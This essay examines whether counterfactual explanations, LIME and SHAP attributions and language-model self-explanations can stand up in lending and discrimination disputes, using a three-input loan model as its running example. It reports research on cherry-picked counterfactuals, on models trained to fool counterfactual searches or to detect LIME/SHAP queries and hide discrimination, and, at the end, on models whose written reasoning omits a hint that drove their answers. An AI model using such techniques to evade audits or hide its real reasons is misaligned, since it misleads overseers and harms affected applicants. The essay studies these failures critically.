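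The distance formula doesn't determine which of the three to report. If exactly half of all applicants have each feature, every MAD is 0.5 and every change adds 2 to the distance, so the three tie. If the split is uneven, the MAD of a yes-or-no input is zero. The formula would then divide by zero, and the lender's programmers would have to choose another divisor.

Lawyers like counterfactual explanations because they have the same form as the test for a but-for cause and people can understand them without statistics. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) describes them as a way to advise people while keeping the model's workings secret. The EU's Court of Justice suggested something similar in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

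The short sentence about income does not tell the applicant what else the lender considered or how much each input counted. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient from necessary reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods give only sufficient ones. In the loan example, an adequate income is sufficient to reverse the refusal but not necessary, because a different postcode would also reverse it. An applicant who hears only about income could easily conclude that only income mattered.

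Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the answer depended on how they measured distance:

| Distance measure | Race | Grade average | Exam score |
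|---|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, unscaled | White | 5.3 | 28.9 |
| Squared changes, scaled by each input's spread | White | 3.4 | 33.4 |

A grade average of 5.3 is impossible on the usual American scale, which stops at 4. But both counterfactuals changed the student's race, which is evidence that the model's prediction depended on it. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

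### The lender's choice among true answers

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that scaling inputs by their spread in the data is somewhat arbitrary. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while a competitor's data make it $10,000. Suppose an applicant could get a loan from either lender by earning $8,000 more or by staying in the same job for another year. On the first lender's scale, $8,000 is worth 1.6 years, so staying is the smaller change. On the competitor's scale, it is worth 0.8 years, so earning more is the smaller change.

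Distance in the data is also a poor measure of the effort a change would take. Barocas and colleagues think that people who want to reapply need to hear about the changes that would be easiest for them to make. This is sensible, but it gives the lender in the loan example a respectable reason to leave out the postcode, since moving house is expensive. Barocas and colleagues also point out that explanations focused on what people can easily change may hide that a decision depended largely on something they cannot change, such as race.

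The counterfactual also depends on the search program used to find it. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods can produce significantly different counterfactuals. Bordt and colleagues point out that a single method can generate many counterfactuals for one person, with no principled way to choose among them. In a dispute, the party with something to hide chooses which one to present.

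Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, show how such a party could cover its tracks. They imagine a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, whom a lender has refused. These are two of the altered files that would get the loan:

| Altered file | Inputs changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Male, €28,000 | 2 | 1.044 |
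| Permanent job, €26,000, aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

A lender that promises in advance to report the file with the fewest changes has to reveal that gender matters. If it instead looks at both files before announcing that it reports the one at the shortest distance, it can send the second file and still appear to have followed a rule.

Hinns and colleagues also tested this kind of deception on census data. The provider generated ten counterfactuals for each person and avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. It told the auditor that it simply chose the one with the fewest changes. The auditor had the model, the code and the random seeds, but found nothing wrong in the first ten cases. Among the first 100, a better counterfactual existed in eight.

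An auditor without the seeds would find the deception harder to detect. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the program that could not change the sensitive inputs needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted one, so the quality of the explanations did not reveal the deception. Hinns and colleagues conclude that setting rules in advance will work better than trying to detect deception afterwards. A litigant, however, needs only one better counterfactual to prove cherry-picking under the provider's stated rule.

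### Training a model to fool the search

A company can also interfere with the model itself. Many programs that search for counterfactuals start at the person's real file, move step by step towards a different decision, and stop once no small step improves the result. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to exploit this.

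Each network was trained together with a small, secret change to its inputs. When an auditor runs the counterfactual search on ordinary files, two groups need similarly large changes to get a better decision, so the model looks fair. When the company adds the secret change to the favoured group's files, the same search finds that much smaller changes are enough for that group. In one illustration, the secret change altered a man's age by half a year.

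Slack and colleagues used data on German borrowers, with women as the protected group, and on crime in American communities, with mostly Black communities as the protected group. The figures below are average distances to a better decision, for two of the four search methods they tested:

| Data and search method | Protected group | Others | Others with the secret change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, Wachter and colleagues' method | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
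| Crime, DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |
| Loans, Wachter and colleagues' method | 5.65 | 5.08 | 3.16 |
| Loans, DiCE | 6.31 | 6.81 | 3.38 |

In the first row, the secret change made a better decision 20 times easier to reach. The network was still almost as accurate as an ordinary one (80.9% against 81.2%). The change had a much smaller effect on the loan data, probably because the search could alter only seven inputs there, compared with 99 in the crime data.

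The counterfactuals in this experiment could all be true, but the auditor is misled by assuming that the search has found the nearest ones. The trick is therefore a greater threat to comparisons between groups than to one applicant's check of a particular change. Starting the search from a randomly altered file cut the advantage to 1.2 times, although the accuracy of the network trained against that defence fell to 75.3%. Letting the search use fewer inputs also helped, with little downside. The trick cannot work against a search that checks every possible file, as anyone can do with the loan model.

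Slack and colleagues assumed that the company knows which method the auditor will use. An expert could file a description of the method with the court under seal before the company hands over the model. Neither side could then tailor its work to the other's.

### Full lists and free queries

The obvious remedy for selective reporting is to report more. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several counterfactuals, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods* recommends combining the results of several methods. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues that having many counterfactuals need not be a problem, because an organisation can rank them by preference and report the first. That works if the organisation commits to the ranking before seeing the results, which the dishonest lender in Hinns and colleagues' example avoids doing.

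In the loan example, three changes would each reverse the refusal on their own, and one of them is a different postcode. But with the cut-off at 30, a different postcode helps only when combined with an adequate income, so the lender would have to list pairs of changes as well. Larger models may need sets of three, and 50 yes-or-no inputs allow 19,600 of these, which is more than any applicant would read.

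Outsiders can also use the extra counterfactuals in a long list to build a faithful copy of the model, as *Unveiling the Potential of Counterfactuals Explanations in Employability* (2023) warns. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist providing long lists for that reason. A protective order can address much of this concern in a lawsuit, but not for the notices a lender sends to everyone it refuses.

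A different remedy is to let applicants test the model themselves. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes "counterfactual interrogation rights", under which people could submit altered versions of their own file and see the results before going to court. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) suggests something similar with a limited number of attempts. The limit protects the company's model, but people then have to guess well which details to change. An applicant with ten attempts who doesn't know that the lender uses postcodes may change only their income each time.

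Some theoretical work supports giving people several queries. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) proves that a dishonest provider can always invent an explanation that hides its use of a discriminatory input, and that nobody can detect the lie from that one explanation. Detection requires several deliberate queries, and in the worst case a search of every possible input. It took far fewer queries in an experiment on German credit data. The provider can block users who ask too often, though a court order could forbid that.

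Evidence from real disputes is harder to interpret. Stewart reviewed 168 legal cases about algorithms. Claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had some access to evidence, but in only one of the 11 where they had none. Stewart says this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. Stewart also did all the coding alone and, in borderline cases, counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases are more likely to be able to do that, which makes the gap even less informative.

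One American case shows how useful a well-chosen query can be. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, a woman over 55 applied to teach English online, and the company's software rejected her automatically. She applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. HR Dive reports that the applications were otherwise identical. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, alleging that the software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In 2023 the company settled for $365,000 while denying the allegations.

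Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, notes that according to the complaint the software in that case applied fixed age limits, so it was not a learned model. The same test would still work on a learned model that received a date of birth, but a result near the cut-off would need repeated runs if the output is partly random. Loan applicants should not try the test on their own, because lying to a lender about income can be a crime. They need an official way to submit test files, which is a good practical argument for Stewart's proposal.

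### Changing the file and changing a life

When an expert changes the postcode in the loan model, everything else in the file stays the same. In people's lives, changing one thing usually changes others, so a counterfactual can be true of the model but useless as advice. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant who hears that a higher income would secure a loan and so moves to a better-paid job. The model also counts time in the current job, which has just dropped to zero, and the lender refuses again.

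The loan formula can produce the same trap. With the cut-off at 30, an applicant with an adequate income, a short history and the wrong postcode scores 40. The lender correctly reports that a different postcode would give a score of 10. The applicant gives up a good job to move and now has a low income. The new score is 30, so the lender refuses again.

A counterfactual can also go out of date, because lenders regularly refit their models. Suppose the original applicant, with a score of 60, is told that an adequate income would secure the loan and spends a year finding better work. The score falls to 40 as predicted, but the lender has since lowered its cut-off from 50 to 30, so the loan is refused again. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour. Without such a rule, a counterfactual describes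 only the model that made the original decision.

For a claim about a past decision, the model that made the decision is often the right one to describe. If the lender promised to ignore postcodes, a court needs to know what happens to the decision when only the recorded postcode changes, and it doesn't matter whether anyone could move house without changing jobs. A legal question about the person is harder to answer this way, because income, credit history and postcode often change together, and all three may be connected with ethnicity.

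### The same applicant of another race

American courts often describe discrimination in counterfactual terms. Phenomenal World (2019), an online magazine, discusses the test from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a federal appeals case. The test asks how the employer would have acted if the worker's race, and nothing else, had been different. That sounds like an instruction an expert could carry out on a model. In the loan example, it has at least three versions:

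| What changes with ethnicity | Score | Cut-off of 50 | Cut-off of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the file does not record it | 60 | Refused | Refused |
| The postcode | 30 | Loan | Refused |
| The postcode and low income | 10 | Loan | Loan |

The first version would clear every model without an ethnicity field, even one that relies entirely on proxies. With the cut-off at 30, the other two give opposite answers, and an expert cannot determine from the model which of them describes "the same person".

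Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this problem has no technical solution. The title refers to a comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to see how New Yorkers treat a white man. For Kohler-Hausmann, such an experiment changes only the signs of race. Slavery, segregation and immigration law created the racial categories that Americans use, and those categories still shape where people live, what they earn and how others interpret what they do. If so, two people cannot differ only in race.

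Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an action, as "cruel" does. To decide whether a lender discriminated by penalising certain postcodes, a court would need to establish how those areas came to be as they are and what lenders owe the people who live there, and it can't establish either by rerunning the model.

Defenders of the counterfactual test can accept much of this history. Kohler-Hausmann discusses a reply by Greiner and Rubin, who focus on the decision-maker's perception of a person's race rather than the race itself. Nobody can change an applicant's race, but a tester can change the name on a job application. If the employer calls back one applicant and ignores another with the same qualifications, the employer has reacted to the name, and that conclusion doesn't depend on what race is.

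Courts have relied on tests of this kind for decades. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a company allegedly told a Black tester that it had no apartments available while telling a white tester that it did. The US Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue even though she had not intended to rent an apartment. Such evidence seems to have some value even though the two testers had led different lives.

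Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, and that studies based on this idea could establish or discredit claims in court. Discrediting a sound claim seems the more serious risk. A difference between paired applications is strong evidence that the decision-maker responded to a signal of race. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence of equal treatment, because the test covers only the signals the tester changed. A language model that reads whole applications might ignore applicants' names but respond to the name of a university, and the loan formula would pass any test based on applicants' names.

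An opposing party can also challenge the choice of signals. Kohler-Hausmann describes a 2015 case in which the US Department of Justice accused a North Carolina sheriff of targeting Hispanic drivers. The department's expert had sent two observers to watch the roads and record which traffic violators looked Hispanic. The judge excluded the study under *Daubert* because the observers had no stated standard for deciding who looked Hispanic, and the department lost. An expert who swaps names or postcodes in a model should expect to explain why they indicate race.

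### What an opponent can prove by running the model

Most of the problem of selective reporting disappears once the applicant's expert can run the model that made the decision and choose the changes. With the cut-off at 50, the answers for the refused applicant would be:

| Legal question | What rerunning the loan model shows |
|---|---|
| Was the postcode a but-for cause of the refusal? | Yes. With a different postcode, the score is 30 and the applicant gets the loan. |
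| Did the lender keep a promise to ignore postcodes? | No, for the same reason. |
| Is the postcode a proxy for ethnicity? | Nothing, without data on who lives where. |
| Does the lender refuse more minority applicants? | Nothing, unless the expert runs the files of many real applicants and knows their ethnicity. |
| Did anyone intend to disadvantage a minority? | Very little. Emails and test records are better evidence. |

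A reversal is much stronger evidence than a failure to find one. One altered file that reverses the decision is enough to prove that the lender broke its promise about postcodes. An expert relying on testing alone would have to try every possible file to prove that the lender kept the promise, or at least explain why the untested files don't matter.

Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find out that a decision rested on a mistake. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), the evidence that can overturn a decision includes wrong information about a person and overlooked facts that should have changed the result. Huang and Grote find counterfactuals inefficient for detecting errors in data. If the lender's file wrongly records a short credit history, the applicant could see the error in a copy of the file but not in a letter about income. If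 the applicant has a wealthy guarantor, no query will show that this should have counted, because the loan model has no input for guarantors.

Even a complete set of reversals does not show how much each factor contributed. Correcting the income takes 20 points off the applicant's score of 60, a longer history takes off 40, and a different postcode takes off 30. These reductions add up to 90 because the model adds 30 points for a short history in the wrong postcode, and changing either one removes all 30. An expert who tells a jury that the postcode accounts for half the score is therefore claiming more than the counterfactuals prove.

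## Do feature attributions stand up to cross-examination?

If you change each input separately and add up the effects, the total is more than the refused applicant's whole score of 60 points. A feature attribution divides the 60 points among the inputs so that the shares add up to the score. The resulting ranked list suits a lender that has to state its principal reasons, or an expert who wants to show a jury a bar chart. But there are several correct ways to divide the points, and the postcode can rank first or last depending on which one is used.

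### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and SHAP, the two best-known attribution programs, both run the model on altered files. LIME builds a simple approximation of the model around one applicant:

1. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's file.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the original.
4. It fits a simple formula to the weighted scores, usually a fixed number of points per input, and reports those points as each input's importance.

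A formula like that can't reproduce the loan model exactly, because the loan model adds 30 points only for a combination. If all eight possible files have equal weight, the best fit gives 25 points for a short history, 20 for low income and 15 for the postcode. If each change to the applicant's file cuts the weight to a quarter, the best fit gives 34 for history, 24 for the postcode and 20 for income. The expert's choice of weighting moves the postcode from last place to second.

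SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The program starts with the file of a reference applicant and switches the inputs, one at a time, to the refused applicant's values. Each input gets credit for the change in score when it switches. Because the order affects the credit, the program averages over all possible orders. For a reference applicant who has none of the three features and scores 0, the calculation is:

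| Order of switching | Income | History | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, history, postcode | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Income, postcode, history | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| History, income, postcode | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| History, postcode, income | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Postcode, income, history | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Postcode, history, income | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| **Average** | **20** | **25** | **15** |

Whichever of history and postcode switches second collects the 30 points for the combination, so on average each gets half. The general formula for the share of input *i* is:

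φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

- *n* is the number of inputs.
- *S* is a group of the other inputs, and |*S*| is its size. The sum covers every possible group, including the empty one.
- *v*(*S*) is the score of a file that takes the inputs in *S* from the refused applicant and the rest from the reference applicant.
- The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* switch before *i*. The sign ! means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1.

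For the postcode, the groups are nothing, income, history, and both. Their fractions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and adding the postcode changes the score by 0, 0, 30 and 30. Multiplying each change by its fraction and adding the results gives 5 + 10 = 15, as in the table. With 50 inputs, the exact calculation would need scores for about 10<sup>15</sup> mixed files, so SHAP usually estimates the shares from a sample. For models built from decision trees, a shortcut gives exact answers.

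### Choosing the reference applicant

The formula does not specify who the reference applicant should be. Here are four reasonable choices for the loan example:

| Reference | Reference score | Income | History | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three features | 0 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Only a short history | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Average over all eight kinds of applicant | 22.5 | 10 | 16.25 | 11.25 |
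| Applicants who just passed | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is correct, and its shares add up to the gap between 60 and the reference score. The postcode accounts for the fewest lost points when the applicant is compared with someone who has none of the features, and the most when the applicant is compared with someone who has only a short history. History gets no share in the second comparison because the two files don't differ on it.

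An attribution chart can look more authoritative than it is when its shares add up exactly. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that an exact total shows only that the shares account for the chosen comparison, not that the comparison was appropriate.

Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of a credit notice can justify the choice of reference applicant. The notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so they favour a reference applicant close to the passing score. This choice also matches one of the comparisons in the official commentary, but in the loan example it attributes nothing to the postcode.

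### Early tests of attribution methods

Some of the first systematic tests were of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model most. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image models with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. In a second test, they trained models on data with shuffled labels. If a map explains what a model learned, it should change when that learning is removed. Some methods passed, but others, including guided backpropagation, produced much the same map for a broken model as for a working one.

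Bordt and colleagues found a similar problem with SHAP. They trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random labels. The first was 96% accurate and the second 36%, but their SHAP charts were hard to tell apart. An expert can easily make the same comparison before testifying. Charts that look alike are a serious problem, but a clear difference shows only that the chart depends on the model in some way.

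In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a company could rig a model so that LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. Both programs query the model with artificial files, many of which look unlike any real person's. Using data on criminal defendants, American communities and German borrowers, Slack's team built models that discriminated by a trait such as race when they scored real people, but switched to a harmless rule when they detected an artificial file. LIME and SHAP then tended to report the harmless factor as the important one.

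*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that later work proved such a disguise can succeed even when the model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model. An expert who reads the code may well find the part that detects artificial files. Rerunning the model on real applicants' files would also help expose the disguise, because the model has to discriminate on those files.

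Explanation programs also disagree when no one has designed them to mislead. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem" in 2022, after interviewing data scientists and comparing the inputs that popular methods ranked highest. In an example from Bordt and colleagues, four methods explained one model's prediction about a person's income, using census data. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while a counterfactual method attributed the largest share to capital gains.

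### A proof about SHAP

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution lets anyone infer how the model would respond to a change in an input. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for the reference. It is linear if, whenever the inputs don't interact, each one gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties. For any test that looks only at such an attribution, they proved that, in the worst case:

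specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting an input that matters, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that doesn't. Tossing a coin does as well as reading the chart. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the applicant's file but get the same attribution, because they also differ far away, where the reference input lies.

The theorem applies to flexible models such as neural networks, and to inputs with more than a few possible values. It doesn't cover the loan model, which still shows the same kind of mistake. The applicant's short history gets a share of zero when the reference also has a short history. A juror would probably conclude that the short history made no difference, yet a longer one would cut the score from 60 to 20.

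A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if a small increase in an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other simple local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

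They recommend running the model many times instead. They calculate that, if the model's output doesn't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would be enough for ten inputs. When a 5% change in an input changes the output by more than 1%, those runs would detect it over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This takes little computing for an expert who has a copy of the model.

### Have newer methods done better?

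Researchers have become better at detecting manipulated explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated Slack's attack and tested whether measures of faithfulness could distinguish them from correct ones. In one case, a common measure that changes the top-ranked inputs and records the effect gave the false explanation the better score, 0.035 to 0.006. A new measure, AXE, always gave the correct explanation the better score.

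But a company can also change a SHAP chart without tampering with the model. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) took a model that predicts income from census data and grouped people's ages into 12 ranges before running SHAP. For one person, age fell from the most important factor to the fifth, and its weight fell from 0.99 to 0.37. For others, age fell by as many as 20 places. Merging two racial categories could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing. Grouping ages is routine, so someone reading the code might not find it suspicious. An opponent should therefore ask for the chart with the inputs exactly as the model received them.

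Other limits are mathematical. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together. Two equally accurate models may rely on different ones, so a faithful ranking has to change between models. A ranking can stay the same only if it misdescribes one of the models or leaves the two inputs unranked. This matters less in court than in research, because a court usually wants to know about one particular model. But it means a lender can change its stated reasons by refitting the model, with no loss of accuracy.

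SHAP has also had mixed results on language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied it to 116 features inside a language model, then altered the features directly and measured the effects. SHAP's estimates of how much each feature mattered correlated at about 0.26 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect. Its estimates of whether a feature pushed the output up or down had no significant correlation with them. An applicant needs to know whether something counted for or against them, so these estimates would be a poor basis for testimony.

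### How well do these tools explain credit refusals?

The most relevant evidence for the loan example is more favourable to SHAP. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner and Spiess worked with the nonprofit research group FinRegLab to test attribution tools on records from a large American credit bureau. They selected 3,000 people who would have been refused a credit card because a model estimated their risk of default at above 10%. Tools from five companies and four open-source tools each listed four reasons for every refusal.

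The researchers had no list of correct reasons, so they used two indirect tests. In one, they looked for the person who most resembled the refused applicant on the four named factors. If those factors really explained the refusal, the model should refuse the lookalike too. In the other, they changed the four factors, generally in the applicant's favour, and checked whether the model would now approve the card. The averages for complex models, which had hundreds of inputs, were:

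| How the tool chose four reasons | Lookalikes approved | Applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest shares towards refusal | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

A good tool should have a low figure in the middle column and a high one on the right. SHAP did much better than chance, and LIME did barely better than chance. SHAP tools that ranked factors by size regardless of direction did worse, with 15% to 24% of lookalikes approved, probably because such a ranking can include factors that helped the applicant. On a simple regression, the gap between SHAP and LIME narrowed, and LIME did better at finding changes that led to approval.

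These results don't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues, who asked how a model responds to a small change in one input, whereas Blattner and Spiess asked which factors distinguish refused applicants from accepted ones. SHAP can identify those factors well and still predict poorly what would happen if one of them changed. Even with the best tool, changing all four factors got only 15% of the refused applicants approved. Many were far above the 10% limit, and the changes had to stay within the range of the data. Still, a lender could not use these lists to show that an applicant would have been approved but for the named reasons.

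The tools also disagreed. For complex models, two tools using the better version of SHAP shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. When the researchers counted closely related factors, such as different measures of loan balances, as the same, the figures rose to about 2.3 and 1.5. The credit bureau had required the researchers to hide some factors' names, so they could not test how well lenders translate a tool's output into the words on a notice. An opponent would also mention that JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth helped pay for the work.

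A more recent analysis by Shanklin and colleagues shows what can go wrong when a notice has to be short. They examined a method for choosing reasons that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later sought to patent. The method calculates Shapley shares against an approved reference applicant and reports the largest. In their example, a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to a measure of risk, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5.

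The Shapley formula splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a two-reason notice would name missed payments and credit applications. But correcting either omitted factor would remove the full 4, more than correcting either named one. If the lender had recorded the card use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it. The same happens in the loan example with the reference who has none of the features. A two-reason notice names history and income, although a different postcode alone would have secured the loan.

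Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone is not a complete solution either. Shanklin and colleagues note that two factors can hide each other's effect, as income and postcode do with the lower cut-off. The American duty to give accurate reasons remains in force despite the 2025 withdrawal of the federal circulars on learned models, but it doesn't specify which ranking to use.

### The argument of Bordt and colleagues

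Bordt and colleagues' case against using post-hoc explanations such as LIME and SHAP between opponents runs roughly as follows:

1. The party giving the explanation wants to make its decision hard to contest.
2. It can choose among many technically defensible explanations of the same decision.
3. There is no correct explanation against which the other side could test its choice.
4. It can therefore pick the explanation that suits it, and nobody can show that the choice was wrong.

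The conflict of interests is hard to dispute once a lawsuit is likely. A lender risks penalties if it lies, but those penalties deter only false statements, and every row in the table of reference applicants is true.

The claim about choice also has strong support. Bordt and colleagues say that the choice of model can change an explanation, as can the method, its settings and the reference. They fitted two kinds of model to data on diabetes patients. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. In another example, with invented data about two groups of people, changing the reference from one group to everybody moved almost all the credit from one factor to another.

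Bordt and colleagues' point that there is no correct explanation holds for explanations that divide credit among inputs. No fact about the loan model determines how to split the 30 points between history and postcode, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that researchers still have no true attribution to measure others against. But there are facts about how the model responds. One run of the model proves that the statement "The postcode made no difference" is false. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out unreasonable methods and catch some inconsistencies, so their argument is strongest against charts that divide credit and weakest against statements that predict what the model will do.

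Defenders of these methods have also found ways to work around the missing answer key. FinRegLab (2023) maintains in an overview of its research that researchers can evaluate the tools systematically without one, as the lookalike test does. Another approach is to try a method on models whose workings are known, such as the loan model. *XAI-Units* (2025) takes this approach, using a set of standard tests borrowed from software engineering. Both approaches can show that one tool is generally better than another, which is useful to a bank buying software, but they cannot show that a particular chart about a particular applicant is right.

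If the lender had to fix its method, settings and reference in advance, it couldn't pick a different chart for each case, but it could still pick a convenient rule at the start. For example, a lender that always compared refused applicants with those who just passed would never have to mention postcodes. It would be better if the judge or both parties chose the method, or if the expert had to report results for several references side by side.

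The other remedy is to give the opponent access to the model. Bordt and colleagues agree that this helps, but they think it makes the explanations pointless, because anyone who can query the model should test its decisions directly and ignore the lender's charts. That is good advice for the loan model, but for a model with 500 inputs, testing every pair of changes for one applicant would take almost 125,000 runs, and there would be too many larger combinations to test. An expert could use an attribution to choose which inputs to try first. The expert would then testify about the runs and not about the attribution, so it wouldn't matter much if the attribution had pointed to some unimportant inputs.

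The argument is weaker for credit notices, because the applicant has no access to the model and the alternative may be a hand-picked list. Four reasons from a good SHAP tool are much better than four random ones. But the lender still chose them, and a court should not treat them as a finding about what caused the refusal.

### Questions for an expert who relies on SHAP

Suppose the lender's expert shows the jury a SHAP chart with 25 points for history, 20 for income and 15 for the postcode, and testifies that the postcode mattered least. The applicant's lawyer has read the expert's report and has had the model rerun. These are the questions that matter, with the best honest answers:

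| Question | Best answer |
|---|---|
| With whom did you compare the applicant? | With someone who has none of the three features, so that the chart covers all 60 points. |
| What if you compare the applicant with someone who has only a short history? | The postcode gets 30 points, income 20 and history none. |
| Is that chart wrong? | No. It answers a different question. |
| When did you choose your reference, and which others did you try? | I chose it before running anything. I also tried three others, and all the results are in my report. |
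| The shares add up to 60. Does that show they are right? | No. Any reference gives shares that add up to the difference in score. |
| Did you group or recode any inputs first? | No. I used them exactly as the model received them. |
| Did the software estimate the shares? | Not here, because three inputs need only eight scores. For a larger model I would repeat the estimate and report how much it varied. |
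| What is the method's error rate? | Nobody can calculate one for the shares, because there is no agreed correct answer. I therefore checked my conclusions by rerunning the model. |
| With a different postcode and nothing else changed, would the applicant have got the loan? | Yes. The same is true of a higher income or a longer history. |
| Does your chart show that the postcode is not a proxy for ethnicity? | No. That would require data about who lives where. |

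An expert who can give these answers is careful and probably credible, and a judge might well admit the testimony. But the answers limit the claim that the postcode mattered least to a single comparison. The answer about a different postcode weakens the claim most, and it comes from rerunning the model, not from SHAP. An expert who has to admit to trying several references and reporting only one is in a much worse position, because the jury may then doubt the rest of the report.

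The applicant's expert would face the same questions. If the expert presented a seemingly damning chart that gives the postcode 30 points, the lender's lawyer could ask why the reference applicant has a short credit history. The best answer is that the expert wanted to isolate the postcode's effect on people with short histories. Changing the postcode in the applicant's own file does this more simply and gives the lender's lawyer much less to dispute.

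## Can a language model's own account of its reasons be relied on?

If the lender replaces its formula with a language model, the model can give reasons in plain English. It might write, "Income is low and the credit history is short, so the risk is too high," and then refuse the loan. A jury could follow that more easily than a SHAP chart. But the model generates both its reasons and the refusal by calculating probable next words, and that process doesn't guarantee that the reasons include whatever led to the refusal.

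It matters whether a model writes its reasons before or after its answer. A chain of thought is reasoning written before the answer, and it can affect the decision because each new word the model writes depends on the words already there. An explanation requested after the decision cannot affect it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a version of this in which the model has to justify an answer it has already given, without changing it.

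A chain of thought can be a useful record even if it is incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading it can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching only a model's actions and outputs. It is also written at the time of the decision, before any lawsuit. If the lender's log contains the words "these postcodes are mostly immigrant areas, so the risk is higher", the applicant can use it as evidence much like an incriminating memo.

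Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set a stricter standard for a faithful account. The answer must depend on the written steps, and the text must disclose every critical cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound, though they accept that a model's actual reasoning may be bad. In one example, a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. A careful reader can see that those steps don't lead to that answer, but an omitted cause is much harder to notice because the rest of the text may be coherent.

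### Hints that change the answer

Researchers test whether a model's explanation omits a cause of its answer by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models never mentioned the position in their written reasoning and justified whichever answer they had picked.

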